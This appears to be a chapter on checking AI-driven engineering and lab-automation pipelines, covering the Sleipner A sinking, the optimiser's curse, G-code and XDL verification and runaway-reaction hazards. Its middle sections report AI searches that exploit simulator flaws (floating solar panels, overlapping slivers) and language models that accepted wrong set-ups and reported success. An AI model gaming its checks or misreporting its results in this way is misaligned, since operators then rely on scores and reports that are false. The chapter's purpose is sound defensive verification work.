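The inputs are uncertain too. Suppose the load on the bracket is known to within 5% and the thickness of the printed plate to within 2%. The stress in a bending plate is proportional to the load and inversely proportional to the square of the thickness, so the resulting errors in the stress are about 5% and 4%. If they are independent, they combine to √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4%. On a stress of 202.5 megapascals, that is about 13 megapascals, five times the correction from refining the mesh.

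A result of 200 against a limit of 201 is not a meaningful pass when the plausible range extends to about 215. The pipeline should compare the limit with the top of that range and reject any design whose file doesn't include a range.

### The loss of Sleipner A

The best-documented case of a simulation error passing through a professional design process is the loss of Sleipner A, a gas platform for the Norwegian North Sea. Its decks were to stand on a hollow concrete base 110 metres high. On 23 August 1991 the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger when a wall cracked. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) gives the total loss as about $700 million. Collins and Vecchio had analysed the failure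 for the engineering firm responsible for the design.

The base of the Sleipner platform was a cluster of 24 large cells with small triangular gaps, called tricells, between them. The tricells filled with seawater as the base went down, so their walls had to resist the water's pressure. SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that advised the inquiry by the platform's owner, Statoil, blamed the failure on a serious error in the finite element analysis combined with poorly anchored reinforcement. The analysis had divided the structure into 23,000 elements. Where the wall failed, the calculated shear forces, which act across the thickness of a wall, were 47% too low, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). Other accounts put the shortfall at 43% or 45%.

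Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, reconstructed the design work from internal reports and interviews with the engineers. While trying to save weight and concrete, the engineers found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. They shortened the walls by filling in the sharp corners, but this also reduced the number of elements in each wall from six to four. Some elements were also skewed, with corners 13 or 26 degrees away from square.

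Veritec, an outside engineering firm reviewing the design, raised concerns about long, narrow elements, and the design team had two consultants check every irregular element in the model. The team left the elements in the tricells unchanged. Its handbook reported good results for skew angles up to 45 degrees, and an earlier platform had used similar elements in another part of its structure. The analysis software rejected very irregular elements but accepted these. Veritec's contract covered only the documents that Statoil selected for it, and much of the output went into the next firm's software without anyone plotting it.

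The forces were wrong by almost half, which is an error even if nobody broke a rule, and the designers had a simple way to find it. Wackers concludes that there was "no error" because nobody broke an established rule, and he warns that the mistake looks obvious only in hindsight. He argues convincingly that each decision seemed reasonable at the time.

A tricell wall is roughly a beam held at both ends under even pressure. By symmetry, each end carries half the load, so the shear force there is pL/2, where p is the pressure and L is the length between the supports. NAFEMS uses a length of 5 metres in its simplified model. Under 65 metres of water the pressure is about 650 kilopascals, which gives a shear force of roughly 1,600 kilonewtons for each metre of the wall's height. An analysis that captured 53% of this would have shown about 860 kilonewtons, a difference large enough to find with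 this hand calculation.

Simulation software often checks that the forces at the supports add up to the applied load, but that check might not have caught this error. In the NAFEMS exercise, the forces at the element corners balanced the load even on a coarse mesh, while some shear forces calculated from the stresses had the wrong sign. A useful check compares the force calculated from the stresses inside the wall with the result of the hand formula.

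The designers did make manual checks, but only at the locations that software had identified as critical after testing several thousand locations under several hundred load cases. Collins and colleagues explain that one program underestimated the shear in the ends of the tricell walls and another overestimated how much shear they could resist, so the software did not select these locations. A pipeline that sends a person only the designs with poor or borderline scores has the same weakness, because a wrong score can also keep a design from being reviewed. Some of the designs and locations for human review should be chosen at random or from a standing list that does not depend on the simulation.

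Finding and fixing the faults in the software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the replacement with the hand methods used for the first platforms in the 1970s. Most of the replacement was built before the new computer results arrived. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Industriminne Draugen, 2018) reports that Norwegian Contractors' own inquiry reached the same main conclusion as Statoil's, and that a full-scale trial of eight test sections confirmed the cause. A more detailed analysis by Collins and colleagues predicted failure under 62 metres of water, close to the actual 65, although by then they knew where the wall had broken.

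Correct forces alone would not have saved the platform. Statoil's investigators found that the joint needed a separate detailed analysis, which nobody had done. Ivar Holand (1997), writing for SINTEF, included among the lessons of the accident automatic warnings in commercial software and more teaching of basic structural mechanics. Such warnings are worth having, but one about skewed elements would have repeated a concern the team had already considered and dismissed.

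### Why a search through many designs makes errors worse

The Sleipner engineers were refining one structure, but design software can generate thousands and keep the one with the best score. Selecting designs this way introduces another error, even when the simulation is right on average.

Suppose software produces 1,000 brackets that can each carry 400 newtons. A simulation estimates the strength of each one, with a normally distributed random error that has a standard deviation of 5%, or 20 newtons. The average estimate will be very close to 400 newtons. But the highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest estimate will be about 465 newtons, which is 16% too high. If the requirement were 440 newtons, about 23 brackets would pass, although none is strong enough.

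Simulations tend to overestimate the performance of the design they rank highest, an effect decision analysts call the optimiser's curse. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of designs searched, from about 8% for ten to 24% for a million. Running the winning design through the same simulation again does not help, because it gives the same result.

Real designs differ in quality, which makes the problem smaller. If the true strengths also vary by 5%, the winner's score will be about 23% above the average, and about half of that lead will be real, so searching is still worthwhile. The problem is worst late in a search, when all the remaining candidates are variations on one good idea and differ mainly in their errors.

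In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) checked an AI agent's design in an independent simulation that the agent never saw. The agent, GPT-6 Astra, redesigned a magnesium stent, a small mesh tube that holds an artery open, by changing up to about 1,650 values in its CAD model. One of its designs scored 25% better than the original on the measure of strain that the agent was trying to reduce. The independent simulation was more detailed and included squeezing the stent onto its balloon and damage to the metal. In that simulation, the design was 14% less strained than the original.

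The gap between 25% and 14% is not a clean measurement of the curse, because the two simulations measure slightly different things. Both showed a real improvement, but anyone who had planned on 25% would have been disappointed. The main run used only 15 simulations, and a search through thousands of designs would have had many more chances to find one that scored well by luck.

### Designs that exploit the simulator

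Some errors are systematic. If a simulator overrates a particular kind of shape, a search for high scores will tend to produce shapes of that kind.

In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) used a language model to write programs that arranged solar panels in three dimensions. A simulator traced the sun's rays through a summer day in Boston and calculated the energy each structure collected. The first search found structures about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air. The simulator did not require panels to be attached to anything, and light could pass underneath the floating ones.

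The researchers added a program that starts from the panels on the ground, follows shared corners from panel to panel, and penalises any structure with a panel it cannot reach. The next search again produced very high scores, this time from stacks of overlapping panels and slivers less than a millimetre across. The gaps between them were too small for the ray-tracing code to detect, so several panels could absorb the same sunlight without casting shadows on one another. After another repair, the best design with the same panel area as an earlier human-designed open cube produced 2.9% more energy than the cube.

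A coding agent helped find both faults and wrote the repairs, but a human expert was also examining the results. Both exploits were easy to recognise once somebody looked at the shapes, but an unreviewed pipeline might have ordered the floating panels. The repairs may also allow other exploits. For instance, a rule that counts panels as connected when they share a corner would accept a heavy panel hanging from a single point.

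Such behaviour is much older than language models. Joel Lehman and colleagues published a collection of cases from evolutionary computing in 2020. In one well-known case, simulated creatures meant to evolve a way of walking became tall towers that covered the distance by falling over. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Dharna, Lu and colleagues add 26 cases from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented first-hand accounts. They argue that large pretrained models have not solved the problem and can make it worse. These anecdotes show that it happens to experienced researchers who were not looking for it, though they can't show how often.

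An operator can look for weak checks before any agent does. *NeutronGym* (2026), a set of tasks in which agents design neutron instruments against a simulator, ran probes without any AI model on each family of tasks before treating a pass as evidence of skill. Four of its task designs failed. For brackets, an operator could similarly submit a solid block, an empty file, a sheet as thin as paper and a few hundred random shapes. If any bad submission passes, the checks need repair.

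### Surrogate models outside their training data

A surrogate model inherits the errors of the simulations or measurements it was trained on, and adds its own. It can be very accurate for designs similar to those in its training data, but its predictions are unreliable for designs that are very different.

Suppose the stress in a flat plate, in megapascals, is 3,200 divided by the square of the thickness in millimetres. A plate 8 millimetres thick then has a stress of 50, and one 10 millimetres thick has a stress of 32. A straight line through these two results gives 41 at 9 millimetres, where the true value is 39.5, an error of only about 4%. But software that minimises weight will move towards thinner plates. At 4 millimetres the line predicts 86 megapascals and the true stress is 200. If the limit is 100, the plate passes the check even though its true stress is twice the limit.

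A neural network can fit a curve much better than a straight line can, but if the data stop at 8 millimetres, the network has no data on smaller sizes either. The most attractive designs are often outside the range of the training data, because people have already tried the ordinary ones. In chemistry, a dye unlike any in the training data may have the best predicted properties but the least reliable prediction. Average error on randomly withheld molecules hides this problem, since most of them resemble molecules in the training set. Withholding whole chemical families gives a more realistic estimate of the error on unfamiliar molecules.

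A popular safeguard is to train several surrogate models and reject designs on which they disagree. This catches some bad predictions, but the models can agree on a wrong answer where they all lack training data. For example, straight lines of stress against thickness, fitted to different samples of plates between 8 and 10 millimetres thick, would all predict far too low a stress at 4 millimetres and might agree closely. The pipeline should also refuse any design outside the range of the training data.

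Range limits work well for a handful of values but poorly for hundreds, because each value can be within its range while the combination is completely new. The stent had about 110 adjustable values for each of its 15 simulations, so no surrogate model could have learned the whole space from so few simulations. A more dependable method is to run the full simulation or experiment on each promising design, add the result to the training data and search again, though this gives up some of the surrogate model's speed.

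### What the remedies cost and which errors they share

Every remedy shares some assumptions with the simulation it is supposed to check:

| Remedy | Main cost | Errors it can share with the first simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Second solver with a new mesh | at least one more run, often a slower one | wrong loads, fixings or material data |
| Load cases hidden from the design agent | one more run per case | faults in the solver, mesh or material data |
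| Uncertainty estimate | often dozens or hundreds of runs | anything that nobody chose to vary |
| Safety factor | extra weight, material and sometimes lost function | kinds of failure missing from the calculation |
| Physical test | materials, machine time, delay and often the test piece | wrong requirements or unrealistic test loads |

A second solver would probably have exposed the Sleipner error. When SINTEF recalculated the forces with different software packages after the accident, it got significantly higher values. But the second solver needs its own mesh, and preferably its own description of the loads and fixings, written by someone or something else. If both solvers read a file that puts the load on the wrong face, their results will match but be wrong. For the stent, the detailed model took 17 to 39 hours per run, compared with about two hours for the ordinary one. That is far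 too slow for checking every candidate, but a day of computing is reasonable for a final design that many people will use.

Asking an agent to write the second solver from scratch is not yet a good substitute. *WorldSolver* (2026) tests whether agents can write working physics simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol got the best overall score, 48.7%, and Claude Opus 5 got 46.7%. The score includes visual quality, and newer models may do better. Setting up an established program is easier than writing a new one. Even so, Starostina and colleagues had a person write the set-up for their simulations, because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success.

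Hidden load cases take little effort to add and address a different problem. A bracket optimised for a load pointing straight down may have almost no resistance to a sideways knock. The final check could tilt the load by ten degrees or move it to the edge of the plate. This makes most sense when the agent has seen all the published loads, as in Hephaestus-CCX. The hidden cases have to be realistic, or the pipeline will reject good designs for failing under loads they would never face in use.

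To estimate uncertainty, someone has to list what might vary. A simple calculation like the one for load and thickness is often enough to reject a borderline design, but it doesn't account for the soft plaster unless someone listed it. Estimating uncertainty from a hundred two-hour simulations takes more than eight days on one computer. A surrogate model is faster, but it adds its own errors to the estimate.

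Safety factors are the oldest remedy, and they cover many errors at once. If the score of a selected bracket overstates its strength by 16%, a nominal factor of 1.5 still leaves a real factor of about 1.3. But an agent that minimises weight leaves no spare metal beyond what the factor requires, and larger errors can use up the whole margin. The Sleipner wall needed to hold back 70 metres of water. The design code's formula predicted failure at 120 metres, an apparent factor of 1.7, but the wall failed at about 65. A factor on the static load also does little to prevent a bracket from cracking through vibration.

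Physical tests share the fewest errors with the simulation. The operator should test the winning design and a few of the other candidates, chosen at random (a later section covers how many pieces to test). If the predictions are right for the random designs but too optimistic for the winner, the selection process probably favored a design that the simulation overrated, and a larger margin will help. If the predictions are wrong for all the designs, the model needs fixing.

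Some products are much easier to test than others. Once a robot has made a sample of dye, measuring its colour takes minutes, so a pipeline can measure every dye and use the simulation only to decide which ones to make. Measuring the load at which a bracket breaks destroys the bracket, and finding out whether another one cracks after a month on a running pump can take a month. Operators will be tempted to rely on simulation most for these slow failures, so a new class of bracket should go through at least one long test before the pipeline makes it without review.

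## Checking the instructions sent to the machines

A bracket's design can meet every requirement and the finished part can still be wrong, because the machine works from a separate set of instructions. The instructions may use inches where the design used millimetres, leave out a step, or put two steps in the wrong order. They may also be written for a machine that differs slightly from the one in the workshop.

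Here is part of an invented G-code program for drilling the pump bracket. Height zero is the top of the plate, and the notes in brackets explain each line:

```
G21 G90          (millimetres, absolute positions)
T2 M06           (load tool 2, the 8 mm drill)
S1200 M03        (start the spindle)
G00 X10 Y10      (move quickly to the first hole)
G00 G43 H1 Z20   (apply the length of tool 1, go to 20 mm above the plate)
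G01 Z-10 F100    (drill slowly through the plate)
```

The fault is in the fifth line. A milling machine stores the length of each tool to calculate where the tip is, and this line applies the length of tool 1 while tool 2 is in the spindle. If tool 2 is 30 millimetres longer, its tip is 30 millimetres lower than the controller calculates. The drill then hits the plate at full speed instead of stopping 20 millimetres above it. The same six lines would work correctly if the two tools were the same length.

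Order matters just as much in chemistry. This XDL is supposed to dissolve some table salt in water and then move the solution to a bottle:

```
<Add vessel="flask" reagent="water" volume="50 mL" />
<Add vessel="flask" reagent="sodium chloride" mass="5 g" />
<Transfer from_vessel="flask" to_vessel="bottle" volume="50 mL" />
<Stir vessel="flask" time="10 min" />
```

The robot pumps the water into the bottle while much of the salt is still at the bottom of the flask, then stirs the empty flask for ten minutes.

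Both examples have valid syntax, so the equipment can read and carry out every line. Whether the action is safe depends on facts outside the file, such as which drill is in the spindle. Delley, Coller and colleagues call this difference the "syntax-to-safety gap" in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, a 2026 paper from Google.

### Three checks on a chemical procedure

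*Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes a University of Glasgow workflow that turns published syntheses into XDL. "Chemputation" is the paper's word for programming chemical robots. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes the XDL. The workflow then runs three checks and returns any errors to the model for another attempt, up to six rounds.

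The parser, an ordinary program that checks the file against the rules of the language, lists syntax errors, badly defined units, and missing hardware or reagents. It would accept the salt example because every vessel and unit in it is valid.

Next, a "critique agent" compares the XDL with the original text and looks for steps that are missing or out of order. It would probably notice the misplaced stirring. The critique agent is also GPT-4o, with different instructions, so it could repeat an earlier misreading of an ambiguous sentence. It still seems to help, because translations of eight test procedures were worse without it.

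Finally, the workflow maps the XDL onto a description of the specific robot and simulates the run. This catches settings the hardware can't reach, such as a temperature or stirring speed outside its range.

Pagel and colleagues tested the checks on 150 procedures. The parser accepted 149 of the translations (99.33%), and 142 (94.67%) passed all three checks. A pipeline that checked only syntax would have accepted seven translations that failed a later check.

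Pagel and colleagues warn that the checks do not guarantee a complete or accurate translation, although elsewhere in the paper they write that passing ensures accuracy. The warning is the better guide. A simulation of the hardware has no chemistry in it, so any temperature within the heater's range is acceptable whatever is in the flask. In one test, the researchers removed the workflow's reference databases, and a translation passed every check with too high a temperature for boiling a methanol solution. (Checking a synthesis for hazards is the subject of the next section.)

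Comparing the translation with the source also can't fill gaps in the source. Before translating anything, the workflow sorts procedures into executable ones, general blueprints and incomplete ones. When the researchers checked 39 of these labels by hand, the accuracy was only 67.5%. Most of the mistakes involved ambiguously named chemicals or instructions given elsewhere in the text. The workflow had labelled 427 of 717 procedures from ten publications as executable, so many of those labels could be wrong. If an incomplete procedure gets through, the model has to guess the missing value, and the critique agent has nothing to compare the guess with.

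Some guesses are unavoidable. The workflow turned "dropwise" into a ten-minute transfer. When a German procedure called for lifting the flask halfway out of its oil bath, which the robot couldn't do, the workflow lowered the temperature from 65 to 50 °C. Both choices are sensible, but they are design decisions, so a pipeline should record each one and stop if nobody has approved that kind of substitution.

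The researchers ran six of the translated syntheses, four on Glasgow's Chemputer robot and two on an Opentrons OT-2, a commercial robot that pipettes liquids. Five gave the intended product. The sixth, from a paper on sugar compounds, specified 30 extractions with the same solvent, and the workflow changed this to three without asking anyone. The reaction failed, but it also failed for a chemist who followed the published text more closely, so the change was probably not to blame, and the 30 may well have been a mistake for three. Still, a pipeline that changes unusual numbers without alerting anyone will eventually change one that was correct.

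### Self-checks at Pacific Northwest

*AutoLabs* describes the system that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built to write instructions for its robot Big Kahuna. The researchers compared 20 configurations of the system on five experiments, with ten runs each. The configurations differed in whether one agent or several did the work, whether they used a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in steps), whether they had calculation tools, and how they checked the result.

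In guided self-checks, a model worked through a fixed set of questions about units, delays, plates, solvents, transfers and similar details, which made the list of steps more accurate. In unguided self-checks, a model looked for any mistake, up to five times. The unguided checks cut errors in the chemical amounts by 37% in the simplest configuration and by more than half in the others, but they also inserted needless steps that added the water in several portions. They always used a reasoning model, which may explain much of their advantage with numbers, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to the guided checks.

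Most of the errors were ones a tired technician might make. One experiment used an additive supplied as a 1% solution. Models without reasoning treated it as pure, which would have put about a hundredth of the intended amount in each vial. In another experiment, an agent used a calculation tool to find the concentration of 28% ammonia but entered only "ammonia", so the tool used the wrong concentration.

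Agents also left out necessary steps that the request did not mention. They omitted a cooling step about half the time when the description left it out, but almost never in the experiment whose description included it. Standard steps like this belong in a template that the pipeline applies to every run.

The agents received most of the robot's limits as written instructions, with no program to enforce them, and the paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee compliance. Gihan Panapitiya, its lead author, told R&D World that the model tended to lose track of its instructions as a conversation grew longer. A maximum temperature or volume should therefore be enforced by ordinary code, which applies the same limit however long the conversation has been.

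All five experiments ran in the robot's simulation mode, in which the arms don't move, but only the two simplest ran on the physical robot. An engineer had already corrected these procedures but had not noticed that some stirring commands were missing, that caps were assigned to the wrong plate, or that a delay disabled the timers.

### What fixed rules find and what a model finds

A deterministic checker gives the same result every time it runs on the same file, but it catches only faults that somebody anticipated. A language model can find faults that nobody listed, but it can also miss an obvious one or flag a good file.

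In *AEGIS*, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 24 scripts for the OT-2 robot. They planted faults in 13 of them, such as using the same pipette tip for a DNA sample and then a control that must contain no DNA. Two of the other 11, from the manufacturer's tutorials, turned out to contain a real fault.

A program that looked for patterns in the code missed five faults. Finding four of them required following the script's logic, for instance through a loop whose default setting reused the tip. Without written rules, five language models each found all 13 planted faults, but four also rejected six to eight of the nine correct scripts. An operator would soon start ignoring a checker that rejected so many correct scripts. With 22 written rules, the models still found every planted fault and rejected only one to three correct scripts.

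Each planted fault broke exactly one of the 22 rules, so the perfect detection rate with the rules is little evidence of how well the models would detect faults that no rule covers. The models also found these faults without the rules, which is somewhat encouraging.

Results are less encouraging when a model reviews its own translation. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), seven models translated 30 procedures for ELISA, a common laboratory test that uses antibodies, and three models acted as checkers. GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick made almost no difference, whether they checked their own work or another model's, because they approved too many translations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was stricter, and its feedback raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from about 40% to between 70 and 80%.

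Using a different model is therefore not enough. Claude never checked its own translations in this study, so the results don't show whether a strict model would catch its own mistakes. Even Claude eventually passed about 40% of the procedures translated by the weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, although that model's average accuracy was still only about 13%. This suggests that many of the translations Claude passed were largely wrong.

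| Fault | Fixed program | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature above the heater's limit | finds it reliably once somebody has entered the limit | usually finds it, but may overlook it in a long file |
| More liquid than the vessel can hold | finds it by adding up the volumes | may get the sum wrong |
| Pipette tip reused through a default setting | misses it unless the program follows the code's logic | usually finds it |
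| Step in the original text missing from the instructions | usually can't interpret free text | often finds it |
| Odd number in the original text | accepts it if it is within limits | may notice it, or change it without asking |

It is sensible to let either checker stop a job, but never to let a language model overrule a failed limit check. Giving the model less to write also helps. In both AutoLabs and the system by Choi and colleagues, the model writes a structured list of steps, and fixed rules convert it into machine commands. Choi and colleagues found this conversion faster and more accurate than having GPT-5 write the commands directly.

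### Checking a tool path

For milling, software can simulate the whole program before the machine moves. It starts with a model of the raw block and removes the material the cutter passes through on each move. The simulation should show whether the tool or its holder touches a clamp, and whether the cutter enters metal during a fast positioning move. The software then compares the remaining shape with the design to find where the cutter missed metal or removed it by mistake.

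The simulation has to cover the entire path. Suppose the drill moves from one end of the bracket to the other, 5 millimetres above the plate, with a clamp 20 millimetres high in the middle. Both ends of the move are clear, so a program that checks only the end points will approve it, even though the drill would hit the clamp. The simulation must also use the actual lengths of the tools in the machine. If it uses the stored lengths instead, it will miss the wrong offset in the first example.

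Lee (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, proposes a stricter method, in which software divides the workspace into small cubes. The software enlarges the tool slightly to allow for uncertainty, marks every cube the tool will pass through, and tries to prove that none contains a clamp or part of the machine. If the proof fails, the language model that wrote the code receives the line number and the boundaries of the conflict, and tries again. Lee works for a company, SLING AI, and the method is not an established industrial practice. The proof would cover only the clamps as they are positioned in the software's model of the workspace, so it would not rule out a collision if an operator moved one afterwards.

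Much of the published evidence on language models writing G-code is about old models. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which GPT-4 produced more correct tool paths than GPT-3.5 but could handle only simple operations such as drilling. Current models can probably do much better. Lee builds on GLLM, a 2025 system that used a small model trained on G-code and compared its output with a safe path using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. A good score can't replace a collision check, because a path that stays within a millimetre of the safe path could still hit a clamp half a millimetre from the safe path.

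A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, can check both the code and the machine's display. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) tested one on lathe code and screenshots of the lathe's control panel. Giving the model a few worked examples improved its detection of errors on the display and conflicts between the display and the code. The study was about training people who write G-code by hand, but the idea could be useful in a pipeline because the display may show a problem that isn't in the file.

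In 3D printing, a program called a slicer divides the shape into layers and writes the G-code. *Formalizing Linear Motion G-code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (2025) presents GlitchFinder, a tool that analyses the movements the G-code describes instead of just comparing lines of text. It can compare the G-code from a defective surface model with the G-code from a repaired copy and map where they differ. A pipeline could also use this method to compare the output of two slicers given the same file. A large difference is a good reason to stop, but as with a second solver, agreement can't reveal a mistake in the file that both slicers read.

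### When the equipment differs from its model

Delley and colleagues built a simulator that keeps a running record of the laboratory, including the volume in each well, the remaining pipette tips and which plates have lids. Each block of commands must run successfully on a copy of that record before the robot receives it. In one case, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so the simulator rejected the move.

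The agent changed the plan to mix the liquid with seven tips, which fitted. But mixing left a film of concentrated dye inside those tips, which later washed into the samples and added about 41% more dye than intended. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, so it looked faulty. The new plan had passed simulation because the simulator did not model liquid clinging to plastic. Delley and colleagues report that the agent found the cause by repeating the mixing with a different tip left dry.

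They also describe a dilution in which every step should have halved the concentration. The agent used the default tip position, on the floor of each well, where dense dye collected. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. At a factor of 1.45, ten steps would dilute the dye about 41 times instead of 1,024 times. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing over the full depth brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

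*PRISM* (2026) simulates robot movements and plate transfers but not liquids, reactions or biology, so its developers have a person review the science of procedures that pass the simulation. They also found that an AI model sometimes misdiagnoses a simulation error or adds a new one while trying to fix it. A pipeline should therefore repeat all the checks after every repair, including those the file had already passed.

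A trial with cheap materials can find faults that the simulator doesn't model. Delley and colleagues used food colouring and water for this reason. Similarly, machinists may run a new program in the air above the workpiece or cut the first part in foam. Testing each new type of procedure once costs far less than testing every design, though the trial should be repeated when the tools or layout change.

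### Keeping the approved file unchanged

These checks don't help if the machine runs a different file. The cause is usually mundane, such as an operator loading last week's version or an agent making another improvement after approval. Someone with access could also deliberately alter a file to weaken a part.

A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, detects changes made to the file after it was checked, because changing even one character gives a different string. The pipeline stores the hash when the file passes its checks. The machine's controller recalculates it just before the run and blocks the job if the two differ. A digital signature also shows which person or system approved the file. Version control keeps every earlier version and a record of who changed what, so an investigator can find the exact instructions behind a bad part.

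The approval should cover more than the G-code or XDL. Somebody could replace tool 1 with a longer or shorter one without changing the drilling program at the start of this section. The signed package should therefore also include the design, the tool lengths, the clamp positions or vessel connections, and the versions of the software that wrote and checked the instructions. The controller should confirm as many of these as its sensors allow. The agent that writes the instructions must not hold the signing key, or it could approve its own changes.

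A signature doesn't show that a file is correct, and it can't detect interference once the machine has started. *An End-to-End Framework for Verifying and Validating Manufacturing Design Integrity* (Jablonski, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that protects the design and G-code files and checks the translation between them, the machine's movements during the run and the geometry of the finished part.

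## Checking a planned synthesis for hazards and prohibited products

A robot can carry out a chemical procedure exactly as written and still burst the flask or make a harmful product, because the checks on machine instructions don't consider how much heat a reaction gives off or what the product does to people. A pipeline that makes chemicals therefore needs one separate check for accidents during production and another for prohibited products. The accident check is mostly arithmetic once somebody has measured the right quantities. The product check depends much more on law and on judgements about the customer.

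### How hot a reaction can get

Many reactions release heat, which the equipment has to remove. Chemists assess such a reaction by working out what would happen if the cooling stopped. They start with the adiabatic temperature rise, the amount by which the mixture would warm if the whole reaction took place and no heat escaped:

adiabatic temperature rise = heat released per mole × concentration ÷ heat capacity per litre

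Suppose one step in making the dye releases 100 kilojoules per mole of reagent. The reagent's concentration is 2 moles per litre, and it takes 1.8 kilojoules to warm a litre of the mixture by one degree. The temperature rise is 100 × 2 / 1.8, or about 111 degrees.

Usually some of the reagent has already reacted by the time the cooling fails, and the equipment has removed the heat from that part. Only the remainder can warm the mixture further:

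maximum temperature after cooling fails = starting temperature + unreacted fraction × adiabatic temperature rise

If the step runs at 40 °C and half the reagent has not reacted, the maximum temperature is 40 + 0.5 × 111, or about 96 °C.

A pipeline can easily get the unreacted fraction wrong. If a robot adds the reagent slowly and each drop reacts at once, the fraction stays near zero, and stopping the pump soon stops the heating. But if the flask is too cold or the stirrer has stalled, the reagent accumulates. Running this step at 30 °C can therefore be more dangerous than running it at 40 °C. If 90% of the reagent is still unreacted at 30 °C when the cooling fails, the mixture can reach 130 °C. The Glasgow workflow that translated published syntheses lowered one reaction from 65 to 50 °C because of a hardware limit. A change like that needs a new hazard calculation, even when it appears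 to make the run safer.

### When the mixture would decompose

Whether 96 °C is dangerous depends on what other reactions can occur in the mixture at that temperature. Many organic mixtures decompose when hot, often releasing gas and more heat than the intended reaction. Chemists test for this by heating a few milligrams in a sealed capsule and recording the temperature at which the sample starts to generate heat.

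The temperature at which the instrument first registers heat is not a safe limit, because slower decomposition happens below it and can warm a large, well-insulated batch over many hours. Engineers therefore calculate a lower temperature, here called the 24-hour limit, from which a perfectly insulated batch would take 24 hours to reach its fastest rate of decomposition.

Francis Stoessel, a Swiss process-safety engineer, devised a widely used set of five criticality classes that combine these numbers. They compare the maximum temperature after cooling fails with the 24-hour limit and with the highest temperature the equipment allows, which in an open vessel is usually the solvent's boiling point. Here are the five classes for the invented dye step, with a maximum of 96 °C in every case:

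| Class | Solvent boils at | 24-hour limit | What happens after the cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 °C | 130 °C | The mixture stops warming at 96 °C, below both limits |
| 2 | 111 °C | 105 °C | It stops at 96 °C, but any extra heat could start decomposition before boiling removes it |
| 3 | 80 °C | 130 °C | The solvent boils, and the vent and condenser must cope with the vapour |
| 4 | 80 °C | 90 °C | Boiling is the only thing that keeps the mixture from decomposing |
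| 5 | 111 °C | 85 °C | Decomposition can take over before the solvent boils |

Software can assign the class instantly, but it needs measured values for the heat of reaction and for the decomposition. When a value is missing, the pipeline should stop instead of filling in a typical one. Values will often be missing because a newly designed molecule has no published data.

The quantities also have to be right. In *A chemically-aware validation framework for benchmarking large language models* (Zhang, 2026), a language model trained on published catalyst recipes gave 367 milligrams of an ingredient where the original recipe used 840. Zhang counts this as the correct order of magnitude, which is reasonable for a first draft. But overstating the quantity by the same factor would more than double the concentration in the dye step and increase the temperature rise from 111 degrees to about 254.

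The check needs a separate calculation for gas pressure. Suppose a robot caps a half-full 10-millilitre vial containing 0.01 moles of a reagent, and each molecule of the reagent releases one molecule of gas. If none of the gas stays dissolved, the pressure in the remaining 5 millilitres of space rises by about 50 atmospheres at room temperature. A half-full vessel of any size would reach the same pressure with the same mixture, so working with small volumes doesn't prevent the pressure rise.

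### Why a safe small run does not license a large one

The adiabatic temperature rise is also the same in a vial and in a tank, but heat escapes less easily from the tank. Scaling a vessel from 1 millilitre to 1 litre without changing its shape makes each side ten times as long. Its surface area grows a hundredfold and its volume a thousandfold, so the cooling area per litre falls to a tenth.

The effect becomes clear with some numbers. Imagine cube-shaped vessels with coolant on all six sides, a reaction that gives off 20 watts per litre, and walls that pass 200 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between the mixture and the coolant:

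| Volume | Cooling area per litre | Difference needed to remove the heat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millilitre | 0.6 m² | 0.17 °C |
| 1 litre | 0.06 m² | 1.7 °C |
| 9,300 litres | 0.003 m² | 35 °C |

The reaction causes a barely measurable temperature change in the vial, but in the largest vessel the coolant has to be 35 degrees colder than the mixture to keep the temperature steady. A self-driving laboratory could therefore run a reaction a thousand times in vials and collect almost no evidence about whether it is safe in a tank.

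### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

On 19 December 2007, a reactor burst at T2 Laboratories, a small manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, during the 175th batch of a petrol additive. The explosion killed four employees and injured 32 people, 28 of them at neighbouring businesses.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that the company had not recognised that the reaction could run away. One of the two owners, a chemist, had run about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. None got hotter than 193 °C, and he reported no extreme heating. When the Board had the recipe tested in sealed cells, the intended reaction gave off heat at about 177 °C. Above 199 °C, about six degrees hotter than any of his batches had reached, a second and much more violent reaction began between the sodium metal and the solvent. It heated the mixture at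 1,300 degrees per minute and burst the test cells.

The small reactor was also a poor guide to cooling. It never needed cooling and sometimes needed heating, but operators had to cool the production reactor, which held 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres). If the two vessels had the same shape, the larger one would have 1/21 as much cooling area per litre.

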